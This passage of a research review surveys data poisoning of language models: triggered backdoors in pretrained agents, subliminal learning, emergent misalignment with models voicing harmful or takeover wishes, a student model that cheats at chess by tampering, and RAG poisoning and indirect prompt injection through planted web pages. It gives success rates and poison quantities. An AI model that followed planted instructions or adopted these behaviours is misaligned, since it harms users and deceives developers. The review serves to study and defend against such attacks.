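| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for estimating whether an attacker would succeed somewhere. But the risk to a user who makes one request containing the trigger is the single-try rate, which for the largest model is about one in two with the ordinary trigger and one in 55 with the rare one.

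The two measures also show that successes bunch together. If every try with the rare trigger had an independent 1.8% chance of success, then the share of prompts with at least one hit in 32 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 ≈ 44%

The actual figure was 10.5%. Most prompts therefore never produced the command, and the rest produced it in roughly one try in six. Repeating the same request helps an attacker less than the single-try rate suggests, and finding the right kind of request helps more.

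Clean models never wrote the command. After post-training, the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger and did as well as clean models on standard tests. The researchers searched the agents' output for the command but did not run it. A second language model checked a sample of the commands and judged that 98.5% of those set off by the ordinary trigger and 93.7% of those set off by the rare one would have worked as written.

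Most of this backdoor's effect appeared only during post-training, so it is slightly misleading to say that the backdoor survived it. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with its three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning the average was 92.0%, and the two later stages barely changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had to learn the format of a conversation before it could show the behaviour in one. A developer who tested the model only before post-training could therefore have missed a backdoor that was already there.

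The results also depend heavily on how the attacker writes the poison. Hu and colleagues tried two general designs, and all the figures so far come from the more effective one. Under the other design, the largest model scored 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one. Post-training can therefore look very effective or nearly useless, depending on which poison the experimenters choose.

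### How many documents the planted command took

Hu and colleagues give their main poisoning rate as a share of the corpus, but the number of documents follows from their smaller tests. In one of these, a rate of 0.0005% in the 100-billion-token corpus took 2,500 documents. The main rate of 0.1% is 200 times higher, and

200 × 2,500 = 500,000 documents

An intermediate test is consistent with this, since a poisoning rate of 0.01% took 50,000 documents. The headline result of 92.7% therefore required about half a million poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

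With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the finished 4-billion-weight agent wrote the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual tries. A run with 50,000 documents produced the command on fewer prompts, 0.8%, which Hu and colleagues put down to chance. The agent never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor probably remained, but we can't tell how strong it would usually be from a single training run with 2,500 documents.

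Results in this experiment vary a lot by chance from run to run. One model with 1.7 billion weights scored 20.8% with the rare trigger after 50,000 documents in a smaller corpus, while three models of the same size that had processed ten times as many documents averaged 4.0%.

None of Hu and colleagues' five runs with 250 documents produced the command. Those runs used fewer poisoned tokens than Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment with 250 documents, because the documents were shorter. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, which is 500,000 tokens, or about 200 per document. At that length, 250 documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, compared with about 420,000 in the gibberish experiment, where documents averaged 1,680 tokens. But the run with 2,500 documents used more poisoned tokens than the gibberish experiment and still gave only 1.4%, so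 the shorter documents alone don't explain why 250 were too few.

Hu and colleagues tested the ordinary trigger in the 4-billion-weight model with 250 documents and with about 500,000, but with no number in between. The attack might need most of the half million or only a small part of it.

### A planted preference that faded

The training experiment in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, from July 2026, is more reassuring. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one of two rival car, aircraft or vaccine makers. After pretraining, the preference was about as strong in large models as in small ones when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples and measured the preference again.

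| Weights | Added preference after pretraining | Added preference after fine-tuning | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The points are percentage points above a clean model of the same size. The share that survived fell from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. At lower poisoning rates, the share in the two largest was somewhat higher, between 13% and 21%, but it still fell as the models grew.

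The exact percentages for the large models are not very reliable. Each score rests on 20 held-out test items for each of the three pairs of names, so a remaining effect of one to three points could be mostly noise. After fine-tuning, the effect in the 1.3-billion-weight model was 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points at poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, so a hundredfold increase in poison made almost no difference to what remained. When the poison looked most like ordinary web text, nothing measurable remained in that model.

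### Why the two results point in opposite directions

After post-training, the planted behaviour was stronger in larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiment but weaker in larger models in Graf and colleagues'. The two experiments differ in almost every way that might explain the opposite results.

| | Hu and colleagues | *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* |
|---|---|---|
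| Planted behaviour | One fixed command after a trigger | Preference for one of two names, with no trigger |
| Measure | Share of prompts with the command in at least 1 of 32 tries | How often the model gives the favoured name's sentence a higher probability |
| Model size | 0.6 to 4 billion weights | 65 million to 1.3 billion weights |
| Pretraining corpus | 100 billion tokens at every size | About 40 tokens per weight |
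| Clean post-training | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning only |

Some of these differences make the conflict smaller. Hu and colleagues' strong results come from models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, sizes that Graf and colleagues did not test. Where the sizes roughly overlap, both effects were weak. In Hu and colleagues' smallest model, the ordinary trigger produced the command in only 0.7% of single tries. The measures also differ, because the base models in the agent experiment could not yet show the behaviour properly, which leaves no sound starting figure for calculating how much survived. The rate may have risen with size because larger models learned the command better in the first place, not because they retained it better.

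Other differences between the experiments make the results harder to explain. Graf and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, so at the same poisoning rate their largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as their smallest, yet it kept less of the preference. The amount of post-training doesn't account for the results in any simple way either, because the planted command survived three stages while the preference faded in one.

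The results most plausibly differ because the planted behaviours are of different kinds. Clean post-training data would rarely contain the trigger, so training on it would do little to change how the model responds to the trigger. A preference between two names affects ordinary answers, and training on careful, balanced conversations might weaken it even if those conversations never mention the names. Larger models may learn the new way of answering more thoroughly.

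But Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences. They spread their poisoned data, 0.1% of the total, over dozens of pairs and still found a consistent effect after post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights, with no clear pattern by size. So the type of behaviour can't be the whole explanation, and the choice of fine-tuning data may matter just as much.

Researchers could separate these causes by planting several behaviours in the same set of models, with sizes from 65 million weights to well above 4 billion. They would need at least a triggered command and an untriggered preference. Adding a triggered preference would show whether the trigger or the type of behaviour makes the difference. Each model would then go through both teams' post-training, with several runs per setting and the same measurements after every stage. The number of poisoned documents would stay fixed in one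 set of runs and grow with the corpus in another.

If the command grew stronger with model size and the preference grew weaker under both kinds of post-training, the type of behaviour would be the cause. If both behaviours faded under one kind of post-training and lasted under the other, the cause would be the fine-tuning data. The researchers would also need to give the apparently clean models more harmless training and retest them, because the Llama replication showed that a backdoor can return after its success rate has fallen to zero.

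## Experiments in which the training text never shows the behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, the poisoned text showed the behaviour the researchers wanted to plant. Souly and colleagues' documents contained gibberish, and Hubinger and colleagues' training examples contained exploitable code. A developer who opened one of these documents could have seen that something was wrong. But training on one kind of text changes how a model responds to other kinds, and researchers have used this to give models behaviour that none of the training examples shows.

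### Acting on descriptions

The simplest way to run such an experiment is to describe the behaviour in the training text without demonstrating it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of these chatbots, such as a sentence saying that Pangolin answers in German, but gave no examples of the seven tasks. They then asked the model an ordinary English question in a prompt that named Pangolin, and checked whether it replied in German. The model could not write out any reasoning before replying.

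The models failed when the team trained them on the descriptions in the usual way, but began to succeed when the team reworded each description in 300 ways. With the training set kept the same size, accuracy was about 0% when every copy of a description was identical, but clearly above 2%, GPT-3's score without fine-tuning, once 10% of the copies were paraphrases. Larger models did better in both OpenAI's GPT-3 series and Meta's LLaMA-1. In a harder version, the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, so the model had to combine facts from two documents, which it sometimes did.

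Somebody searching a dataset for strange answers would miss a statement that an assistant answers in German, but somebody looking for such statements could find it in plain words. The same should hold for other poison that describes a behaviour rather than demonstrating it, as in one of the two designs that Hu and colleagues tried. Berglund and colleagues also worked only with fine-tuning. In pretraining, a few thousand sentences would have to compete with billions of others. Their models answered in German only when the prompt named the chatbot or referred to it. When two sources disagreed about a chatbot, the models learned to favour the more reliable one, though the team showed this only for recalling a description, not for acting on it.

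### Subliminal learning

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher, in a process called distillation. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher's trait can reach the student through unrelated text, which they named subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the team prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer a particular animal or tree, such as owls, had it write only numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. The student then mentioned the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. When the teacher gave harmful answers, the student did too, even though the team had removed numbers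 with negative associations.

The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that somebody creates the teacher by changing a model's weights slightly, from θ₀ to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is a small distance. If the student starts at θ₀ and training moves it by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

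‖δ‖² − 2ε (δ · Δ)

So the student gets closer to the teacher whenever δ · Δ is positive and the step is small enough, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out. Imitating the teacher makes it positive. Let J be the matrix that gives how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes a little. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJΔ. If the student takes one training step, at learning rate η, to reduce half the squared difference, then

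δ · Δ ≈ ηε ‖JΔ‖²

The squared length can't be negative, and it is zero only if the change that created the teacher doesn't affect its outputs on those inputs. The inputs don't have to be about owls. But if the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and training it to match them isn't guaranteed to move it along Δ.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' proof as applying only near the starting weights that the teacher and student share, but real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed the whole training process in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits, and a student with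 the same random starting weights learned only to copy the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

On average, the student's updates pointed only very slightly towards the teacher's skill. The cosine similarity between the update and the direction of the skill was positive on 78% of steps, but it averaged 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed towards the skill, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the three outputs as well as before. In this toy network, a slight bias that accumulates over many steps accounts for nearly all of the effect.

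The theory also fits the owl experiment imperfectly, because the teacher's love of owls came from a prompt, which changes no weights, so the teacher and student had identical ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers this case. It reports that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector from the data. Cancelling the student's vector removed over half of the acquired preference. When an animal's vector could not sway the original model at all, the student did not acquire a preference for that animal either. Each model encodes concepts in its own way, so a vector from one model was little help in predicting numbers that another had written. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026)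 cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, which also suggests that the signal depends on one model's quirks and is not a message that any reader could learn to decipher.

### How easily subliminal learning breaks down

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued that the effect is too fragile to be a dependable channel. Most of these experiments use LoRA fine-tuning, in which a setting called rank limits how many directions the update to each weight matrix can take. With 10,000 number sequences per student, Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned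 wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under one that correctly called it Qwen.

That last result should worry auditors. A preference that disappears when the system prompt changes is less dependable for an attacker, but it is also easy to miss, because the system prompt has in effect become a trigger.

The claim about LoRA has not held up. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, November 2026) repeated the comparison, tuning the learning rate separately for each rank. Transfer was then strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also passed on the preference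 strongly. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective than using more sequences. At the higher ranks, 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues report each setting at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so the effect may be much smaller at a developer's usual settings.

Studies also disagree about how much can be passed on this way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that teachers prompted to have a preference passed it on to a meaningful degree in only one of four models, and that the method worked for a single concept but not for a full statement. But in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred more complicated traits by changing the method. They trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3%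 to 59.8% at counting letters. In a weaker version of the experiment, the student reached 44.1%, while a control student trained on an ordinary model's answers to the same requests stayed at 26.6%.

A harmless backdoor also passed from teacher to student. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, and then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. In a third test, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not learned to cheat.

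In the backdoor and chess tests, however, the student learned from more than text, because at each position it copied the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens. A developer distilling its own model can obtain these probabilities, but nobody can supply them by posting on a website. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a version of the backdoor with text alone, using 4.5 million number sequences. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a random mathematical function, the student learned part of the function when trained on probabilities but only the format of the answers when trained on text.

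The need for a shared starting model is a serious obstacle to poisoning through web pages, because a developer who pretrains a new model starts from fresh random weights that no existing teacher shares. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. The requirement is much easier to meet in post-training, when a company uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, or fine-tunes an open model on the outputs of somebody else's variant of it. In those cases it helps to know which model wrote the data.

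### Narrow training with broad effects

A model trained on one kind of bad behaviour can go on to misbehave in ways that the training data never shows. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls that did not have this effect: training on secure code, and training on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. The second control is more informative because its code was also insecure, and only the apparent reason for writing it differed. The model therefore seems to learn what sort of assistant would slip insecure code to a user who hadn't asked for it.

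How often the effect appears depends a good deal on how it is measured. The original study's best-known figure, about 20% misaligned answers, came from eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the figure was 6% on 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance. They wrote a longer test, in which the model completes 240 unfinished sentences three times each and a second language model scores the results. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and compared it with a twin trained on secure code.

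GPT-4o again became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein also did two runs on each of 12 open models. Two models became misaligned in both runs, and three more in only one. The two that did so consistently, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, have 671 billion and 235 billion weights, and across all the models the effect grew with size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012). Emergent misalignment is therefore far from universal, but the exceptions are mostly small models, so they should not reassure developers of large ones.

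Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about prevention. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early kept at least 90% of the coding skill with no detectable misalignment. They conclude that the problem comes from overtraining and that developers can avoid it. But they found the safe stopping points by comparing each model with a matching one trained on secure code. A developer who didn't know the code was insecure would have no such comparison, and would be unlikely to suspect overtraining, since these models had made only one pass through the data. Other remedies don't always remove the behaviour either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common fixes lowered the rate of misaligned answers but left some that returned in particular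 contexts, including harmless ones, so such a fix can leave a developer with something very like a backdoor.

Betley and others followed this up in December 2025 with data that looks innocent. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) mentions their finding that training on facts about Hitler made a model adopt a Hitler persona. The follow-up also introduced inductive backdoors, in which a model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from a pattern in the data, although no example contains the two together. Someone checking such a dataset one entry at a time might have no reason to remove any entry, because the pattern exists only across the collection. It is also unclear whether the attack would still work if this data were a small part of an ordinary dataset, and Draganov and colleagues write that nobody knows whether attacks of this type can go unnoticed in standard datasets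 or training.

### Text about AI systems

If a model can pick up a persona from facts about a person, it might also pick one up from what people write about AI. Much of that writing, from science fiction to safety research, is about machines that deceive or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining four 6.9-billion-weight models on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and stories. AI systems behaved badly in the documents given to one of these models and well in those given to the other.

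The team then gave each model thousands of situations and asked which of two actions, one aligned and one misaligned, an AI assistant would take. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, but not those in a second, held-out set. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
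|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to the second set of questions. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of misaligned answers by only six points, and only on questions that resembled the documents. Each question offered two actions, so a model that guessed would choose the misaligned one half the time. The ordinary model and the one trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI were both close to that rate. The error bars cover different wordings of the prompt but not repeated training runs, so a gap of six points is hard to interpret.

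After identical post-training, and with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model with extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. They also report that other ways of adding such documents left a lasting increase in misaligned actions, so an attacker who used one of them might have succeeded.

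These are choices between two written options, which are quite different from actions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that models pretrained on any of Tice and colleagues' four types of data, including examples of good behaviour, were still susceptible to emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

The method looks impractical for poisoning. Each synthetic set contained about 7.5 million documents and 5.5 billion tokens, some 13,000 times as many tokens as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor. An outsider could not add that much text to a developer's corpus. The developer easily could, and Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding it only in the last tenth of training. Ordinary writing about AI, however, can affect models without an attacker. The filtered model's lower scores suggest that this writing already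 makes models somewhat worse, although a model trained on less text about AI may also answer questions about it differently for other reasons.

### What a reader of the data could catch

Reading the data works best where the text states the behaviour, as in Berglund and colleagues' descriptions and Tice and colleagues' stories. A search for statements about how AI systems act would find both. Reading the data can also work for insecure code, which ordinary security tools can often detect, if the developer realises that bad code can affect more than a model's coding. *Covert Influence Between Language Models* argues that people can get better at recognising data that causes emergent misalignment as they learn how models generalise, for example that models can infer a persona from narrow evidence. People can't learn to recognise the data used in subliminal learning in the same way, because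 the numbers have no meaning to interpret.

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with up to 1.4 billion weights learned planted responses that appeared nowhere in their training text. Draganov and colleagues report that none of the 11 data-level defences they tested could reliably stop the preferences they planted. However, Feng and colleagues cite a later investigation in which both people and language models could often identify the planted preference by reading the text.

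Even someone who could detect every pattern in a dataset would have trouble declaring it safe, because the effect depends on the model as well as the text. Number sequences that leave one model unchanged can give another a strong preference if it shares the teacher's starting weights or if the developer trains it with a different LoRA rank. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors of synthetic data consider how developers will use it.

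Most of the fine-tuning results also come from training on only one kind of data. Schreiber and Goldstein's affected models were trained only on insecure code, and the students in the number experiments were trained only on their teacher's output. The effect might be much weaker if a company mixed the same examples into a large and varied dataset. But a company that distils one of its own models may well train on a single teacher's output, and people who fine-tune a model for one job often use a narrow dataset.

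## Experiments with documents planted where a model searches

The training experiments all changed a model's weights. Other researchers have left the weights alone and tested documents planted where a model searches.

### How retrieval works

Suppose someone asks an assistant how often to descale a Tarnbeck, the kettle whose maker falsely says it never needs descaling. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries. A search tool ranks the documents it can reach, and the assistant copies the top few, or excerpts from them, into the model's input next to the question. The model then writes an answer, sometimes with links. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

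In a private collection, such as a company's files, the ranking may depend only on how closely each text matches the question. A program called an encoder turns the question into a list of n numbers, q, and each text into another list, t. Developers train encoders to give similar lists to texts on similar subjects. A common way to score the match is

score = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ

and the search returns the k texts with the highest scores. Web search engines also take account of other things, such as a site's age and reputation.

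A planted document therefore has to meet two conditions. The search must return it, and the model must then repeat its claims or follow its instructions:

P(success) = P(search returns it) × P(answer follows it, once returned)

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared planted texts designed to match the question, to give a false answer, or to do both. In one collection, texts that matched the question but gave no false answer took all five places in the search results, and the attack succeeded 3% of the time. False passages that the researchers had not tailored to the question took about half the places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts designed to do both took 96% of the places and succeeded 97% of the time.

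Some experiments test only the second condition. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), for example, assumes that the search always returns one of the attacker's pages. A success rate measured this way is higher than an attacker could expect on the open web, unless the page appears in every search.

### False statements and hidden instructions

A page with the false claim that the Tarnbeck never needs descaling misleads the model much as it would mislead a person. An indirect prompt injection instead contains instructions meant only for the model, which may be in text that human visitors can't see. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that invisible text on a web page could make ChatGPT's search tool assess a product favorably despite bad reviews on the same page.

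False statements and instructions need different defences. A filter that looks for commands will miss a false product ranking, and fact-checking won't stop an instruction, because it makes no factual claim. Instructions can also do more damage when the model can act. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that safeguards designed for programs that only produce text don't transfer directly to agents that can open files or run commands. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection.

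Zou and colleagues tried planting instructions and planting false statements to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. In three document collections, instructions succeeded 62%, 93% and 71% of the time, and false statements 97%, 99% and 91%. They add that earlier researchers had reliably detected planted instructions. So if an attacker only wants to spread a falsehood, instructions may be less effective than false statements and easier to detect.

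### PoisonedRAG

For their main experiment, Zou and colleagues took 100 factual questions from each of three public datasets and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each. They added five false texts per question to collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, taken from Wikipedia and the web. The search returned five texts per question. GPT-4 gave the planted answer to 97%, 93% and 92% of the questions, and the rate ranged from 88% to 99% across all eight models. These rates count any answer that contained the planted one. When the researchers checked the 97% result by hand, it fell to 92%.

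The attacker in this experiment could not read the collection or put questions to the model. In the harder version, the attacker also did not know which encoder the search used, but this made little difference. The attacker did know the exact wording of each question and could add texts to the collection, which an outsider may be unable to do. Zou and colleagues tested whether the exact wording mattered by rewording the questions after writing the false texts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, success fell from 97% to 87%, from 99% to 93% and from 91% to 79%, so the attack still usually worked when the attacker had foreseen the question but not its exact wording.

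Five texts are about 0.0002% of the smallest collection, but they made up nearly everything the model read about the question, so the size of the collection mattered little. Souly and colleagues' models were trained on all the clean text as well as the poison, but in PoisonedRAG the search discarded almost all the clean text before the model read anything.

When Zou and colleagues made the search return more than five texts, the extra ones were clean and the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) says that PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts returned outnumber those with the correct answer. Zou and colleagues' results look more like a gradual decline than a sharp limit, but either way the headline figure was measured on a model given almost no correct text.

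More elaborate systems gave the planted answer somewhat less often. Two designs that assess the retrieved texts before using them gave it 73% to 87% of the time. The false texts were relevant to the question, so a check for relevance did not remove them. An agent that could search several times before answering gave the planted answer 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three sets of questions. Removing duplicate texts had no effect, and a filter for improbable wording could not remove most of the false texts without also removing many genuine ones.

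All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and the attacker's text did not have to pass through a search engine to enter the collection. PoisonedRAG is therefore better evidence about a private collection that many people can edit than about today's web search. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites a finding that the search stage of such systems removes traditional search spam but text aimed at the model still works. Tests on public chatbots include both the search stage and the model.

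### A made-up ranking

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. It cited an invented contest in South Dakota and put him first, ahead of invented journalists and real colleagues who had agreed to be included. Germain told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours.

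Germain also invented a ranking of traffic police officers by hula-hoop skill. When the presenter searched for it on Google during the interview, the AI summary described two of the imaginary officers. Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reported that by May, Google had extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. Google released a spam update in June, but Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, doubted that Google could easily enforce the new rule.

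The chatbots must have found the article by searching, because a day is far too short for a developer to collect a page, train a model on it and release the model. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on the security blog Schneier on Security, nevertheless treats this as training-data poisoning. Searching also allowed the chatbots to find corrections. On 25 February, an anonymous reader of the blog posted an answer in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, named Germain as champion but also said that the article was deliberately fake.

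### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, ran a similar test two years earlier with a made-up eye condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), starting in early 2024. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the condition.

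The papers contained plain signs that they were fake. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says that the authors belonged to a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city and the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up. When she described symptoms without naming the condition, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They reached bixonimania only after she had ruled out other explanations and mentioned long hours at a screen. Someone who asks about the disease by name is much more likely to get a false answer than someone who only describes sore eyes.

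Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show students how training data affects a model, and she attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl, though she also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. Search probably explains at least some of these answers, because at most a few months passed between the first posts and the April answers, which is short for pretraining and release, and Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Asking the same models with search switched off would have helped to separate the effect of training data from that of search.

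The preprint server later removed both papers, but by then a peer-reviewed journal article had cited one of them and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, so the claim had a second source that the removal did not affect. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the article made the disease look more credible to chatbots.

### How often planted pages reach an answer

Both stories report striking answers but not how often the chatbots gave them. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless claims on subjects with little or no reliable coverage, a gap known as a data void, and published one page about each claim. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. This produced 504 answers, one for each combination of claim, chatbot and tone, all collected 25 days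 after the pages went up.

Material from the planted pages appeared in 31% of the answers. It depended heavily on where the page was.

| Type of site | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each type of site carried different claims, and some claims were much easier to plant than others, so differences between single cells may not mean much. But none of the 15 pages left for search engines to find appeared in any of 135 answers. All of them failed the first condition, which was that the search had to return the page.

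The 31% also includes answers that cited a page while doubting it, and seven that only listed a link. Of the 149 answers that used or cited a planted page, 40 warned the user about it. The other 109, or 22% of all 504 answers, passed the material on without a warning. Sceptically worded questions did not significantly reduce how often the pages appeared, but they raised the share of planted material that came with a warning to 41%, from 16% with neutral questions.

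Guerra and colleagues assumed something had already prompted the user to ask about the invented claim. People only ask about a made-up term after coming across it somewhere, so an attacker would also have to spread the term. The researchers did not estimate how often that would succeed.

An attacker may not need an established site, since anybody can post on a large forum. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), a study from Cornell Tech, examines this risk for agents that run many searches to write a report. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, the study found that such agents cite user-written sites, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, in about half of all queries, and that these sites receive nearly a quarter of all citations. The agents therefore often rely on pages that strangers can edit, though most of what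 those pages contain may be accurate.

### Why an uncontested question proves little about a contested one

Germain picked a subject that nobody else had written about. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's figures showed no search interest in it. His page had no rivals in the ranking, and the model had no other text to compare it with. On a contested subject, a planted page has to rank above established pages, and the model reads it next to others that contradict it.

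Germain had needed only a single page to get the chatbot to name him. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published an article that ranked herself first after a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still named Germain. He suspects that this was because the BBC and several blogs had by then written about his claim, even though the BBC article said it was untrue.

Commercial rankings are a more useful test, because many companies want to come first. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. About 44% of the time, it cited a company's own list that put that company first. But ChatGPT can cite a list without recommending the company that wrote it. The search consultant Lily Ray tested 100 questions about business software on Google. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*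 that 83% of the AI answers that cited a self-ranking list did not recommend the company that wrote it. Ray's business includes helping companies that Google has penalised, so she has a commercial interest in the subject. The companies in the other 17% might have been recommended even without their lists.

Guerra and colleagues did not compare their results with those for well-covered subjects, because some claims were much easier to plant than others and a fair comparison would have to keep the subject the same. They attached one claim to a heavily reported news story, and it appeared in one of nine answers. This result covers only one claim, but it fits the other evidence.

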